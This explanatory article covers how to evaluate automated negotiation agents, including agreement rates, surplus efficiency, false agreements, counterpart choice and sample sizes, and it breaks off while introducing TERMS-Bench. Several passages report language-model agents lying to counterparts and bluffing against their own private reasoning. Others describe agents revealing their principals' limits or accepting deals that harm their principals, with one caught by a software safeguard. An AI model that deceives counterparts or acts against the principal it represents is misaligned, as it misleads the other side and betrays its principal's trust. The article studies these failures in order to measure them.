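# How to evaluate automated negotiation agents: agreement rate, time to agreement, deal quality and satisfaction

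## What a negotiation is and when a deal is worth making

An automated negotiation agent is a computer program that bargains on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. It might haggle over a used car, settle a freight rate between a broker and a carrier, or work out the terms of a job offer. The other party is the counterpart, which may be a person, another agent or, in many tests, a scripted program. Judging how well an agent bargains requires more than checking whether it closed a deal, because a deal can leave one or both parties worse off than no deal would have.

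### The agents and the rules they follow

The oldest kind of agent follows hand-written rules, such as giving up a tenth of the remaining distance to its limit with every offer. Learned agents get their behaviour from data or practice. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) describes an early example from Facebook AI Research. The researchers collected 5,808 written dialogues in which two people divided a few books, hats and balls that each valued differently. They first trained a neural network to imitate those people. It wrote fluent messages but bargained poorly because it was "overly willing to compromise". They then trained it further with reinforcement learning, letting it practise against a fixed copy of the imitator and adjusting it according to the points it won.

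Most current agents start from a large language model, a general-purpose text generator, and many get no training in negotiation. A developer writes a prompt that states the role, the principal's limit and the rules, and the model bargains from that. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models this way in *TERMS-Bench*. Other developers add reinforcement learning. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a mid-sized model to buy about 800 products at prices drawn from real listings. They report that existing models, when playing the buyer, often put reaching an agreement ahead of getting a good price. These models gave in within the first few turns, revealed their private limits, or exceeded their own budgets to get a deal.

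All agents negotiate under a protocol, which sets who may do what and when. In the usual protocol, alternating offers, one party proposes terms and the other accepts, makes a counter-offer or quits. They take turns until someone accepts or quits, or the deadline arrives. *An Autonomous Negotiating Agent Framework with Reinforcement Learning Based Strategies* (2021) notes that in a common version of the protocol, the deadline can be a number of rounds or an amount of clock time. A language model's move normally consists of a free-text message and a formal action that ordinary software can read, such as "offer, 85". Liu and colleagues' agents also write private reasoning, which the software removes before the other side sees the turn.

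A negotiation that ends without a deal, whether because someone walked away or because time ran out, is an impasse.

### What each party stands to gain

Each party has an outside option, which is what it can fall back on if the talks fail, such as another supplier, the present job or keeping the car. Negotiation textbooks call the best outside option the BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". The outside option sets the party's reservation value, the worst terms it can accept without doing worse than it would by walking away. *More Terms in Negotiation*, an MIT teaching handout by Rowe, describes it as the point beyond which a party will not go. A seller with a standing offer of 60 from a dealer has a reservation value of 60, if the two buyers are equally easy to deal with. If the dealer raises the offer to 70 halfway through, the reservation value rises too, and an agent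 that still uses the old value may accept a price it should refuse.

When a negotiation covers only price, it is easy to see who gains what. Most contracts settle several issues at once, so an evaluator needs a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome based on how much the party values it. *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (Vente, Kimmig and colleagues, 2020) gives a common simple form, which scores each issue separately, multiplies each score by a weight for the issue's importance, and adds the results. A job candidate might put a weight of 0.6 on salary, 0.3 on location and 0.1 on the starting date.

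Surplus is the gain from a deal over the outside option. In the notation of Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, a benchmark built on business-school exercises, a deal ω gives party *i* the surplus

*s*ᵢ(ω) = *u*ᵢ(ω) − *b*ᵢ,

where *u*ᵢ is the party's utility and *b*ᵢ is the value of its outside option. Adding up the parties' surpluses gives the joint surplus. The sum only makes sense if both numbers are in the same unit, usually money. Vente and colleagues point out that an agent whose utility function someone has multiplied by ten will make exactly the same decisions and appear to perform far better.

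The zone of possible agreement is the set of deals that leave no party worse off than its outside option. Zhang and colleagues include a price at which one party only breaks even, while Zhu and colleagues exclude it because a party with nothing to gain may prefer to avoid the effort. The difference is small for most purposes. Whether a zone exists at all matters much more, as two price negotiations show.

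### A feasible case and a no-deal case

In the feasible case, the seller needs at least 60 and the buyer will pay at most 100. At price *p*, the seller's surplus is *p* − 60 and the buyer's is 100 − *p*, so their joint surplus is 40 whatever the price. Every price from 60 to 100 lies in the zone of possible agreement, and the price they agree on only determines how they split the 40.

In the no-deal case, the seller needs at least 100 and the buyer will pay at most 80. The surpluses are now *p* − 100 and 80 − *p*, which add up to −20 at any price, so any deal would leave the two of them 20 worse off in total than no deal.

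| Case | Price | Seller's surplus | Buyer's surplus | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible (60 / 100) | 60 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Feasible | 80 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Feasible | 95 | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Feasible, price outside the zone | 110 | 50 | −10 | 40 |
| No-deal (100 / 80) | 80 | −20 | 0 | −20 |
| No-deal | 90 | −10 | −10 | −20 |
| No-deal | 120 | 20 | −40 | −20 |

In the feasible case, a price of 110 produces an agreement and the full joint surplus, but the buyer would have done better to walk away. A deal can therefore be bad for one side even when a zone of possible agreement exists. In the no-deal case, a price of 120 gains the seller 20 and loses the buyer 40. An agent that is good at pressing people can thus profit from a deal that should not have been made, and its principal might be quite pleased with the result.

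The parties do not see this table. Each knows its own limit and has to guess the other's from offers and messages. A seller offered 80 cannot tell whether the buyer could pay another 20 or nothing more. If the buyer can pay no more, Rowe's "bargaining range", the distance between the two limits, may be negative, and then no settlement is possible unless one of the limits changes. An agent has to discover a negative range during the talks and stop negotiating.

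A deal can be impossible even when the buyer would pay more than the seller's minimum price. Zhu and colleagues use a land sale in which the price limits overlap, but the buyer insists on complete freedom over how to use the site and the seller will sell only if the present use continues, so no price would make a deal acceptable to both. They had each of 232 language models play both sides in six negotiations, and only 149 of the models ended all six without a deal. The other 83 agreed at least once to a deal that one side could not rationally accept.

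Even when a deal is clearly worth making, we learn little about its terms from knowing that the parties agreed. In *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines*, Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings (2011) work out what rational parties would do when they alternate offers, each knows the other's limit, and delay shrinks the surplus they have to divide. We can apply their reasoning to the feasible case, with the surplus shrinking by a tenth each round and the seller making the first offer.

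- If there is only one round, the buyer must take the seller's offer or get nothing. The seller can ask 100 and keep the whole 40. (Strictly, the seller would leave the buyer a crumb.)
- If there are two rounds, the buyer makes the last offer and could then claim all of the remaining 36. The seller has to concede 36 straight away and sells at 64.
- If there are three rounds, the last offer belongs to the seller again, and the same backward reasoning gives a price of 96.40.

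In all three negotiations, the parties agree on the opening offer. An evaluator who recorded only whether they agreed and how quickly would see three identical results, although the seller gains 40 in one and 4 in another.

### The right number of agreements

Suppose a test contains 100 negotiations, 70 like the feasible case and 30 like the no-deal case. A faultless agent reaches a deal in the 70 and walks away from the other 30, so its agreement rate, the share of negotiations that end in a deal, is 70%. In general, the ideal agreement rate for a test is its share of feasible cases.

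An agent that closed all 100 would have a higher agreement rate than the faultless agent but produce less joint surplus. The parties would gain 70 × 40 = 2,800 from the feasible cases and lose 30 × 20 = 600 on the others, for a total of 2,200 instead of 2,800. An agent that closed 50 of the feasible cases and 20 of the no-deal ones would match the faultless agent's 70% rate but produce a joint surplus of only 1,600. This is why Zhang and colleagues report agreement separately for the two kinds of case. A third of their 1,800 negotiations per model have no zone of possible agreement, so the ideal pooled rate would be about 67%.

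In some tests, the target agreement rate is 100%. In the game with the books, hats and balls, no item has a negative value and both players earn nothing if they fail to agree, so any division is at least as good as none. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, uses as its benchmark a theoretical model in which rational parties agree within two rounds whenever trade would bring a gain, even though one of them holds private information. Expecting agreement in every feasible case is therefore not unreasonable in that setting, though two negotiators who bluff about their limits can easily miss a deal that both wanted.

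The score for an impasse should also depend on whether the case is feasible, because an impasse is the correct result in a no-deal case but otherwise loses the 40 that the two sides could have shared. Liu and colleagues give their buyer a score of 0 for walking away and a negative score for paying more than its budget, which works in both cases. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) instead gives its seller a fixed penalty whenever no deal closes. That is sensible where a good deal exists, but in a no-deal case it would make some losing sales score higher than no sale.

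### What an evaluation asks

Five questions cover most of what one might want to know about a negotiation:

- Was there a deal?
- How long did it take?
- How good was it, for the principal and for both parties together? (This includes Pareto efficiency: whether some other deal would have been better for one party and no worse for the other.)
- Are the people whom the agents represent content with it?
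- How did the agent obtain the other side's consent? Someone may have agreed by mistake, on the strength of a lie, or under pressure.

Current studies concentrate on the top of this list. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* measures the agreement rate, the number of rounds, and the share of the available surplus that the parties realise, with and without a deduction for delay. *The Language of Bargaining* (2026) groups its measures into agreement, division of value, and the course of the talks. Neither includes satisfaction or consent. Zhu and colleagues go further and use language models to count lies. In negotiations over several issues, they found that the side that lied more tended to take a slightly larger share of the surplus, which suggests that measuring value alone would reward some lying.

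Agreement and speed became the usual measures largely because they are easy to collect. An evaluator can check a log for whether an acceptance occurred and in which round, without knowing what either party wanted. Zhang and colleagues similarly call agreement an objective outcome in a task that otherwise has no built-in way to check an answer. Both measures are also easier to compare across settings than utility is. A deal rate of 80% has the same literal meaning for cars as for freight, whereas a utility of 80 depends on who drew up the scale. Measuring deal quality requires much more information. Vente and colleagues note that Pareto analysis requires perfect information about preferences, and they count the difficulty of getting people to state their preferences among the main obstacles to using negotiation agents at all. That obstacle disappears in research where the experimenter writes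 the utility functions, and average utility was by far the most common measure in the work they reviewed. A firm that runs a purchasing agent, however, may have thousands of complete logs but no idea what its suppliers' costs are, and perhaps only a rough notion of what its own buyers would have paid. There may be no way to get this information for a live system, but in a test the evaluator can write both parties' limits into each case before the bargaining starts.

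## Choosing the test cases and the counterpart

An evaluator who sets both parties' limits in each test case strongly influences the result. The same agent can score well or badly depending on how far the limits overlap, who it bargains with, what the software accepts as a deal, and what each side knows at the start.

### Which cases to include

A simple way to generate price cases is to draw the seller's cost and the buyer's value at random from the same range. About half of the pairs will then have no zone of possible agreement. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, compared ten recent models at three levels of disclosure. For their bargaining test, they drew both numbers from 20 to 100 and discarded every pair without a profitable price. This suited their question of how agents find and divide gains, but the test cannot show whether a model would walk away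 when it should. The prompt also gave the agents the range without mentioning the discarded pairs, so an agent that knew only its own limit and reasoned correctly from the prompt would have underestimated the chance of a deal.

Zhu and colleagues used their no-deal case, the land sale, as an entry test and dropped every model that agreed to a deal in any of its six runs. With so few runs, a model that wrongly agrees to a deal one time in ten still has a 53% chance of passing (0.9⁶). Models that pass can also accept bad deals later. GPT-4.1 was one of the 13 models in the final comparison, yet about 7% of its deals were worse than its outside option when the researchers gave it a planning aid. It seems safer to spread no-deal cases through the whole test.

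The width of the zone changes what a case measures. In a wide zone, such as 60 to 100, most pairs of agents will reach a deal, so the case mainly tests who gets the better price. In a narrow zone, a bluff can prevent a deal. In one of Erdogan and colleagues' negotiations, the seller's cost was 22.40 and the buyer's value was 26.60. The seller, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote that an offer of 25 was below its cost, although it had calculated a profit of 2.60 in its private reasoning. It later refused 26, and the talks failed. The same bluff in a zone 40 wide might have earned it a better price. Evaluators should therefore choose the widths deliberately and report results for each. They should also vary the gap between the two sides' limits in no-deal cases, since a seller who needs 100 will find it easier to walk away from a buyer who can pay 50 than from one who can pay 98.

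Cases with several issues can test whether an agent finds trades that benefit both sides, which a case that covers only price cannot. *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) uses a shared pizza to show how issues differ. If two people are both hungry, every slice one gets is a slice the other loses. If both like cheese, they want the same thing and only have to discover it. If one is hungrier and the other cares more about a thick crust, they can trade slices for crust and both come out ahead.

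Zhu and colleagues' PieArena has six scenarios:

| Scenario | What the parties negotiate | Who plays |
|---|---|---|
| SnyderMed | A job offer: salary, bonus, location, start date and so on | Students with students; models with copies of themselves |
| Hire Talent | Another job offer | Students with GPT-5; models with each other |
| IP License | An upfront fee for an invention, and a bonus if regulators approve it | Models with each other |
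| Service Quote | The price of a contractor's job | Models with each other |
| Main Street | The price of a small property | Students with GPT-5 |
| Site Purchase | The land sale, where no deal is possible | Models with copies of themselves |

In the invention licence case, moving money from the fee to the bonus can make both sides feel better off, but this trade is easy to miss. The firm thinks approval is unlikely, so it expects a large bonus to cost it little, while the inventor is optimistic and values the bonus highly.

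The choice of scenario can greatly change an agent's rank. Without the planning aid, Claude Opus 4.5 ranked first of the 13 models in the multi-issue scenarios but eleventh in the price-only scenario. A firm that wants an agent to negotiate freight rates would learn little from the multi-issue result.

### Scripted programs and language models as counterparts

A scripted counterpart responds to every agent by the same rules and costs almost nothing to run, and the evaluator knows exactly which offers it would have accepted. Zhang and colleagues use one to trace a poor result to a particular fault, such as a wrong guess about the other side or badly paced concessions. However, a script contains only the behaviour that somebody thought to include, and an agent tuned against it may just learn its patterns.

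A language model is a more varied counterpart and almost as easy to run in bulk, but the score then depends on the skill of both agents. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024), an early study that introduced the NegotiationArena platform, gives an example. GPT-4 had $100 to divide and offered an even split. GPT-3.5 replied that each should give the other $50, although it had no money to give. GPT-4 pointed out the mistake and then, for no good reason, raised its offer to $60. GPT-4 bargained badly, but it might not have made this mistake against a competent counterpart.

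The cheapest arrangement is self-play, in which a model bargains with a copy of itself. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) ran 100 such negotiations with each of four small OpenAI models and compared them with human results from an earlier experiment. The parties negotiated over a house with an asking price of $240,000. The seller's minimum was $225,000 and the buyer's maximum was $235,000. The median human price was $230,000, midway between the two limits. The median was $225,000 for GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, $226,300 for o4-mini and $228,500 for GPT-4.1-nano.

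At $225,000 the buyer gets the whole surplus of $10,000. The price doesn't show whether the model is a strong buyer or a weak seller, because the same model played both roles. The transcripts suggest weak selling, since several of the models often revealed their limit early when selling. Shah and colleagues also conclude that better models do not bargain better, but four small models from one company are weak evidence for that.

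Davidson and colleagues explain that self-play can overrate a cooperative agent that others would exploit, and underrate an agent that does badly against itself but would beat weaker opponents. Training by self-play can make the problem worse. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) notes that practising against copies is guaranteed to produce the best strategy only in certain two-player games of pure conflict, and that this guarantee doesn't hold when the agent has to work with people. An agent trained against copies of itself should therefore be tested against a different counterpart.

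Self-play is more useful for measuring joint surplus, because it doesn't matter how the two copies divide it. In the SnyderMed job offer, 23 pairs of students reached deals worth 87% of the largest possible joint surplus on average. GPT-5 paired with itself reached 96%. Three of the 13 models did significantly better than the students and six did significantly worse. These averages exclude failed negotiations.

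### Cross-play, swapped roles and repeated cases

In cross-play, different models bargain with each other. Both models in a pair have to play each role, because the role may matter more than the model. Bianchi and colleagues ran 60 games for each ordering of each pair. In a game about exchanging resources, GPT-4 won 76% of the decisive games when it moved second against Claude 2.1. When they swapped places, Claude 2.1 won 72%. Testing only one ordering would have made whichever model moved second look clearly stronger.

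Zhu and colleagues also let each model play both roles against every other, six times per arrangement, and alternated who spoke first. They then estimated each model's skill with a formula that separates it from these advantages. If model *i* plays side 1 in scenario *s* against model *j*, its expected share of the joint surplus is

logistic(θᵢ − θⱼ + γ*x* + φₛ), where logistic(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

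Here θ is a model's skill, γ is the effect of speaking first (*x* is 1 if side 1 does so and −1 otherwise), and φₛ is the advantage of side 1's role in that scenario. With equally skilled models and no advantages, the formula gives 50%. Actual shares vary around the expected value, and the statistical model lets this variation differ between scenarios. The statistical model uses the size of each share, whereas the usual ranking methods for games use only wins and losses.

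The estimates show why swapping matters. Between equally skilled models, speaking first without the planning aid was a slight disadvantage, with an expected share of about 47%, while having the better role in the contractor's quote raised the expected share to about 62%. The skill gap between the top model, GPT-5, and the bottom one, ERNIE 4.5, gave GPT-5 an expected share of about 64%, so a test that always gave ERNIE the better role in that scenario would have hidden most of the difference between them. The skill scores describe only how models divide the deals they make, because an impasse has no surplus to share. Readers have to check agreement rates separately, which ranged from 79% to 96.5%.

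Results from self-play do not always carry over to negotiations between different models. In Erdogan and colleagues' auctions, Gemini 3.7 Flash was the only model that did better with full disclosure when all the traders were copies of itself, but every mixed pairing that included it did worse.

Evaluators should also give every agent the same cases. Usually this means fixing the seed, the number from which a program generates its random draws, so that each agent gets the same limits in the same order. *PrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that sell at personalised prices, does this for every method it compares. A revised prompt for one model raised the deal rate from 99.0% to 99.9% but cut the average profit from $6,749 to $4,143. Both prompts faced the same cases, so a different mix of buyers can't explain the drop. But fixing the seed doesn't make a language model repeat itself word for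 word, so it is still worth running each case several times.

### Human counterparts

If an agent will face people, people are the most realistic counterparts, but also the slowest and most expensive. Zhu and colleagues had business-school students with a semester of negotiation training bargain with GPT-5. The students took 39.7% of the surplus over 68 deals in the property sale and 53.8% over 40 deals in the job offer, though their lead in the job offer could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

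The latest version of the paper, from November 2026, still states that a representative frontier agent "matches or exceeds this human baseline". I would put the claim more narrowly. In the property sale, the student was always the seller and GPT-5 always the buyer, so the result includes any advantage buyers have in that scenario. Most pairs of models in Bianchi and colleagues' price game also settled on the buyer's side of the midpoint. In the job offer, the 95% confidence interval for the students' share runs from 44.5% to 62.9%, which leaves room for a real advantage on either side. The appendix describes this result only as "no evidence of a medium-or-larger difference". Both comparisons use completed deals from one school and one model, which dates from August 2025, and newer models may well do better.

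### What counts as an agreement

Suppose a buyer writes, "I could live with 85 if you can deliver by Friday", and the seller answers, "Great, let's do that." A person would probably call this a deal at 85, though the seller may have agreed only to the price, not the Friday delivery. Software that searches for the last number mentioned could record a deal at 85 even if the seller had replied, "85 is impossible".

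Davidson and colleagues counted a "soft" agreement when the two agents' private notes contained matching terms, and a "hard" one when both agents also used a set phrase to accept. In self-play, Claude 2 reached soft agreement in 61% of games and hard agreement in 26%, compared with 46% and 40% for GPT-3.5. Which model had the higher agreement rate therefore depended on the definition.

The usual remedy is a binding structured offer, in which only the terms in the formal part of a move count, regardless of what the accompanying message says. Zhu and colleagues add a confirmation step in which one side proposes to finish and lists all the terms, and the other must return an identical list. If the lists differ, there is no deal. With three or more parties, the rules must also state whose consent a deal requires.

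Restricting the format does not always change the bargaining much. When Shah and colleagues replaced the conversation with an exchange of numbers, the human median stayed at $230,000 and no model's median moved by more than $500. But a strict format can penalise a model for clerical errors. Claude Opus 4.5 closed 93.5% of its negotiations in PieArena, but only 68% of its final outputs followed the required format exactly, often because it had added an explanation around correct terms. Zhu and colleagues repaired such outputs and reported the format errors separately. Rejecting the outputs would have caused many agreements to be recorded as impasses.

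Safeguards can also hide an agent's errors. Erdogan and colleagues' software blocked any acceptance that would have left an agent worse off than no deal, and scored the negotiation as a disagreement. The software blocked Claude Sonnet 5 thirteen times in the model's 270 negotiations with itself. In one case, a buyer who valued the item at 41.40 accepted a price of 55 while recommending rejection in its private explanation. Without the safeguard, the buyer's principal would have lost 13.60. The test log should record the attempted acceptance as well as the final outcome.

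### What each side knows

A test can reveal the limits that real parties usually hide. Erdogan and colleagues varied how much each agent was told while keeping the cases, models and rules the same. At the lowest level, an agent knew only its own values. At the middle level, it also received a coarse hint, such as that a profitable price existed or how the others ranked the goods. At the highest level, it knew everyone's exact values.

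The largest losses came in double auctions, where three buyers and three sellers each submit one price at the same time. The software matches the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and a pair trades at the midpoint if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. For example, suppose a buyer values the good at 90 and a seller's cost is 30. If they know only their rank, they might submit 75 and 45, and trade at 60. If each knows the other's value or cost, the buyer may bid 35 and the seller ask 85, both hoping for nearly all of the 60 in gains from trade. They then don't trade, and have no second round to revise their prices.

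Something similar happened with nine of the ten models. Moving from rankings to exact values cut realised gains from 94.6% to 64.1% of the maximum for Claude Opus 5.5, from 97.4% to 62.1% for Grok 4.7, and from about 97% to 78% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Sonnet 5 lost less than two points. The matching was nearly perfect throughout, so almost all of the loss came from prices that did not meet.

In two-party bargaining, disclosure could raise the agreement rate and make the deals more lopsided. Erdogan and colleagues score a deal as four times the product of the two sides' shares of the surplus, so an even split scores 1, a 95–5 split scores 0.19 and no deal scores 0. Full disclosure raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70% to 93% in negotiations of up to four messages, but the average score of its deals fell from 0.84 to 0.24. The side that moved first benefited most. When there was time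 for only one offer and one reply, GPT-5.1 as a seller took 97% of the surplus if it made the offer and 0.4% if it had to respond. This is close to what Fatima and colleagues predict using backward reasoning.

With six messages, full disclosure improved the overall score for seven models and lowered it for three. When different models faced each other, all six pairings improved in zones at most 15 wide, but the three that included GPT-5.1 got worse in zones more than 35 wide. An average over all widths would therefore depend largely on how many narrow and wide zones the evaluator had included.

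More information does not necessarily help the side that receives it. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, 100 times under each condition. When only the seller received a ranked list of the buyer's priorities, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither had a list. The seller understood the priorities well enough, but tended to accommodate them without asking for much in return.

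Background detail can shift the price. In a set of variations on the house sale, Shah and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini either just the limits and bargaining conditions or the same facts with a description of the house and nearby sales. The median price was $225,000 in all six variations without the description and between $230,000 and $233,800 with it. Evaluators should therefore treat the prompts as part of the test and publish them with the scores.

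Writing down what each side knows also lets evaluators check for lies. Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-5 the transcripts and both sides' private instructions, and asked it to flag invented facts and false statements about the rules or the speaker's own position, but not vague remarks or bad arithmetic. They had GPT-5.2 separately rate each side's reputation, meaning its suitability for repeat business, on five qualities, including integrity and reciprocity. They did not tell either judge which models were negotiating.

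The researchers chose these two judges from eight candidates by comparing them with two people who had scored 96 transcripts. The correlation with the human average was 0.76 for lies and 0.73 for reputation, though these figures are slightly inflated because the judges were selected on the same sample. The eight candidates agreed only weakly about lies, at 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. I would trust such a judge to compare averages over hundreds of negotiations, but not to decide whether a particular agent lied in a given negotiation.

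On average, Grok 4 told about 11 lies per 100 messages and Gemini 3 Pro about 40. Agents seem to lie more when price is the only issue. o4-mini told 6 lies per 100 messages in the scenarios with several issues and 47 in the contractor's quote. The side with the better reputation rating tended to take a slightly smaller share of the surplus.

### How many cases

Small differences in agreement rate require surprisingly large tests. Suppose one agent truly closes 95% of feasible cases and another 98%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each agent needs about

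*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.95 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.02] / (0.98 − 0.95)² ≈ 590

feasible cases. If only 70% of the test is feasible, that means about 840 negotiations per agent. With 100 feasible cases each, the evaluator would detect the difference only about one time in five.

| True agreement rates | Feasible cases per agent |
|---|---|
| 80% and 90% | 200 |
| 90% and 95% | 430 |
| 95% and 98% | 590 |
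| 98% and 99% | 2,300 |

The last row is a practical problem because many agents already score in that range. The models in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* agreed 98.9% of the time, and those in *PrefBench* more than 99%. Adding harder cases, such as narrower zones, will usually distinguish such agents with less testing than adding thousands of easy ones.

Testing both agents on the same cases can reduce the number of cases needed. About 260 shared cases are enough to tell a 95% success rate from a 98% one if the better agent fails only where the weaker one also fails, but the evaluator still needs about 590 if their failures are unrelated.

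Repeating a case is less informative than adding a new one, since an agent that fails once on a difficult case will probably fail on it again. The usual correction divides the total number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of runs per case and *r* is the correlation between runs of the same case. With sixty cases, ten runs each and a correlation of 0.3, the 600 negotiations provide about as much information as 160 independent ones.

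## Counting agreements in two-party negotiation

An evaluator who has written both parties' limits into the test cases can sort every finished negotiation into one of four groups:

| | Deal | No deal |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible case | Possible deal made (*a*) | Possible deal missed (*b*) |
| No-deal case | False agreement (*c*) | Correct impasse (*d*) |

The raw agreement rate, (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*), is the share of all negotiations that end in a deal. The feasible agreement rate, *a* / (*a* + *b*), is the share of feasible cases that end in a deal, and higher is better. The false agreement rate, *c* / (*c* + *d*), is the share of no-deal cases that end in a deal, and it should be zero.

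If a fraction *f* of the cases are feasible, then

raw rate = *f* × feasible rate + (1 − *f*) × false rate.

An agent that closes 95% of feasible cases and 5% of no-deal cases will have a raw rate of 86% in a test that is nine-tenths feasible, and 50% in a test that is half feasible. Raw rates from tests with different mixes are therefore not comparable. (With three or more parties, the consensus rate takes the place of the agreement rate.)

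A firm that has only its own logs can't fill in the whole table, but it can count the deals that broke its own limit if it wrote that limit down before the talks began.

### Surplus efficiency

None of these rates reflects the price. An evaluator can include it by calculating the agent's share of the surplus, which is its gain divided by the width of the zone. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 was selling with a limit of 49.6 to a buyer with a limit of 82.6. It opened at 88 and sold at 79, so it gained 29.4 in a zone 33 wide, a share of 89%. The share is zero when the price equals the agent's own limit and negative when the price is worse than that.

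The buyer's and seller's roles are easy to mix up. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 was the seller with a limit of 17.8, the buyer's limit was 29.7, and the price was 29.72. They report a share of about zero and present the deal as typical of an agent that gives way, but a seller who gets the buyer's limit has taken the whole surplus.

Surplus efficiency is the average share over all feasible cases, with an impasse counted as zero. Suppose there are *F* feasible cases and the agent closes *A* of them. Impasses add nothing to the total, so only the *A* deals matter:

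surplus efficiency = (sum of shares over the *A* deals) / *F*
= (*A* / *F*) × (sum of shares over the *A* deals) / *A*
= feasible agreement rate × average share per deal.

An agent that closes 90% of feasible cases and takes half the surplus in each deal thus has a surplus efficiency of 0.45. A low agreement rate suggests that the agent holds out too long or walks away too soon, while a low share suggests that it concedes too easily, so the two problems call for different fixes. The formula holds only when gains are measured from the outside option. If an evaluator uses plain utilities instead and the outside option has a nonzero value, the average needs another term for the value of impasses.

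Surplus efficiency gives every case the same weight, however much money is at stake. An agent that wins 3 of the 4 units of surplus available in one case and 10 of the 40 available in another has an average share of 50%, but it has won only 13 of the 44 units overall, or 30%. Equal weights suit a comparison of bargaining skill. A firm that cares about its total profit should instead divide its total gains by the total surplus available.

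### Averages that leave out the failures

An agent's average utility can mean two different things. One average covers all negotiations and the other covers only those that ended in a deal. The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, a tournament for negotiation programs that began in 2010, made both familiar. Bagga, Paoletti and Stathis (2022), in *Deep Learnable Strategy Templates for Multi-Issue Bilateral Negotiation*, borrowed them to compare their own learned agent, DLST, with four others. In a laptop sale, with utilities between 0 and 1, they found:

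| Agent | Average over successful negotiations | Average over all negotiations | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLST | 0.91 | 0.91 | 100% |
| SAGA | 0.89 | 0.89 | 99% |
| ANESIA | 0.86 | 0.86 | 100% |
| KakeSoba | 0.82 | 0.77 | 94% |
| AgentGG | 0.91 | 0.71 | 78% |

AgentGG, one of the winners of the 2019 competition, ties for first when results are averaged over successful negotiations only, but comes last when failed ones are included. It had to work with incomplete knowledge of its user's preferences, which may explain some of the failures. An agent can raise its average over successful negotiations by accepting only the very best offers. It could rank first on this measure by closing one deal in a hundred at a superb price.

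Readers can also use the three columns to check a published result. AgentGG's 78% times 0.91 is 0.71, so its failures must have counted as roughly zero. In a later tournament in the same paper, an agent named Libra averaged 0.56 over successful negotiations and 0.71 over all of them. These averages can both be right only if Libra scored higher in some domains by failing than by agreeing. This is possible if its outside option was very good, but an error in the table seems more likely.

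Businesses also leave out failed negotiations when they quote their average margin on closed deals, which makes their results look better. In one version of Zhang and colleagues' test, the agent bought goods for resale in 192 scenarios. GPT-4o-mini's average margin on its deals was 26.6%, about the same as the 26.1% of a rule that gave up 1% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer. But GPT-4o-mini made a total profit of $19,786, compared with $37,111 for the rule, mainly because GPT-4o-mini ended 66% of its negotiations without a deal and the rule ended 35% that way.

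Two agents with different agreement rates have closed different sets of cases, so their averages per deal aren't quite comparable. In the same group's main test, Claude Opus 4.6's surplus efficiency fell from 0.78 in the easiest feasible cases to 0.45 in the hardest. An agent that failed to close the hard cases would probably have a higher average simply because those cases were left out.

### Three imaginary buyers

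Suppose three buying agents each face 100 cases. In 65 of them a deal is feasible, with the same limits as in the earlier example (seller's limit 60, buyer's limit 100). In the other 35 no deal is possible, as in the no-deal case (seller's limit 100, buyer's limit 80).

- The Closer always agrees. It pays 96 in the feasible cases and 100 in the others.
- The Selective agrees in 60 of the feasible cases, at 80, and walks away from everything else.
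- The Holdout agrees in only 30 of the feasible cases, but at 65.

The Closer gains 4 in each feasible case and loses 20 in each no-deal case, for a total of 65 × 4 − 35 × 20 = −440. The Selective gains 60 × 20 = 1,200, and the Holdout gains 30 × 35 = 1,050.

| Measure | Closer | Selective | Holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement rate | 100% | 60% | 30% |
| Feasible agreement rate | 100% | 92% | 46% |
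| False agreement rate | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Buyer's mean gain per case | −4.4 | 12 | 10.5 |
| Buyer's gain per deal | −4.4 | 20 | 35 |
| Average share per feasible deal | 10% | 50% | 87.5% |
| Surplus efficiency | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The Closer has the highest raw agreement rate, followed by the Selective and then the Holdout. Ranking them by gain per deal reverses that order. The Selective has the highest mean gain over all cases, followed by the Holdout and then the Closer. Mean gain is the best measure for a buyer who bears the results of all 100 cases.

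The Closer has a positive surplus efficiency even though it loses money overall, because surplus efficiency excludes the no-deal cases. An evaluator therefore also needs to report the false agreement rate, and preferably the size of the losses, since a false agreement that costs 1 matters less than one that costs 20. The Closer's mean gain also depends on the mix of cases. It would break even if 83% of cases were feasible. If all cases were feasible, it would gain 4 per case, and its only apparent fault would be that it negotiates too softly.

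The Selective only narrowly beats the Holdout. If the Holdout closed 35 feasible cases instead of 30, still at 65, it would gain 1,225 and overtake the Selective. The sellers would still much prefer the Selective, which leaves them 1,200 in total, compared with 150 from the Holdout (or 175 with the extra five deals). Surplus efficiency measures only one side's gain, so an agent can score high even when much of the joint surplus is lost.

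### The simulated counterpart in TERMS-Bench

TERMS-Bench, which Zhang and colleagues at Stanford published in May 2026, reports all of these measures for 13 language models. Each negotiation is over a single price between 0 and 100 and lasts at most ten rounds. The agent bargains with a program whose limit, urgency (a number from 0 to 1) and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive) are hidden. The agent sees only the program's prices and messages. GPT-5.2 writes the messages but doesn't influence the program's decisions.

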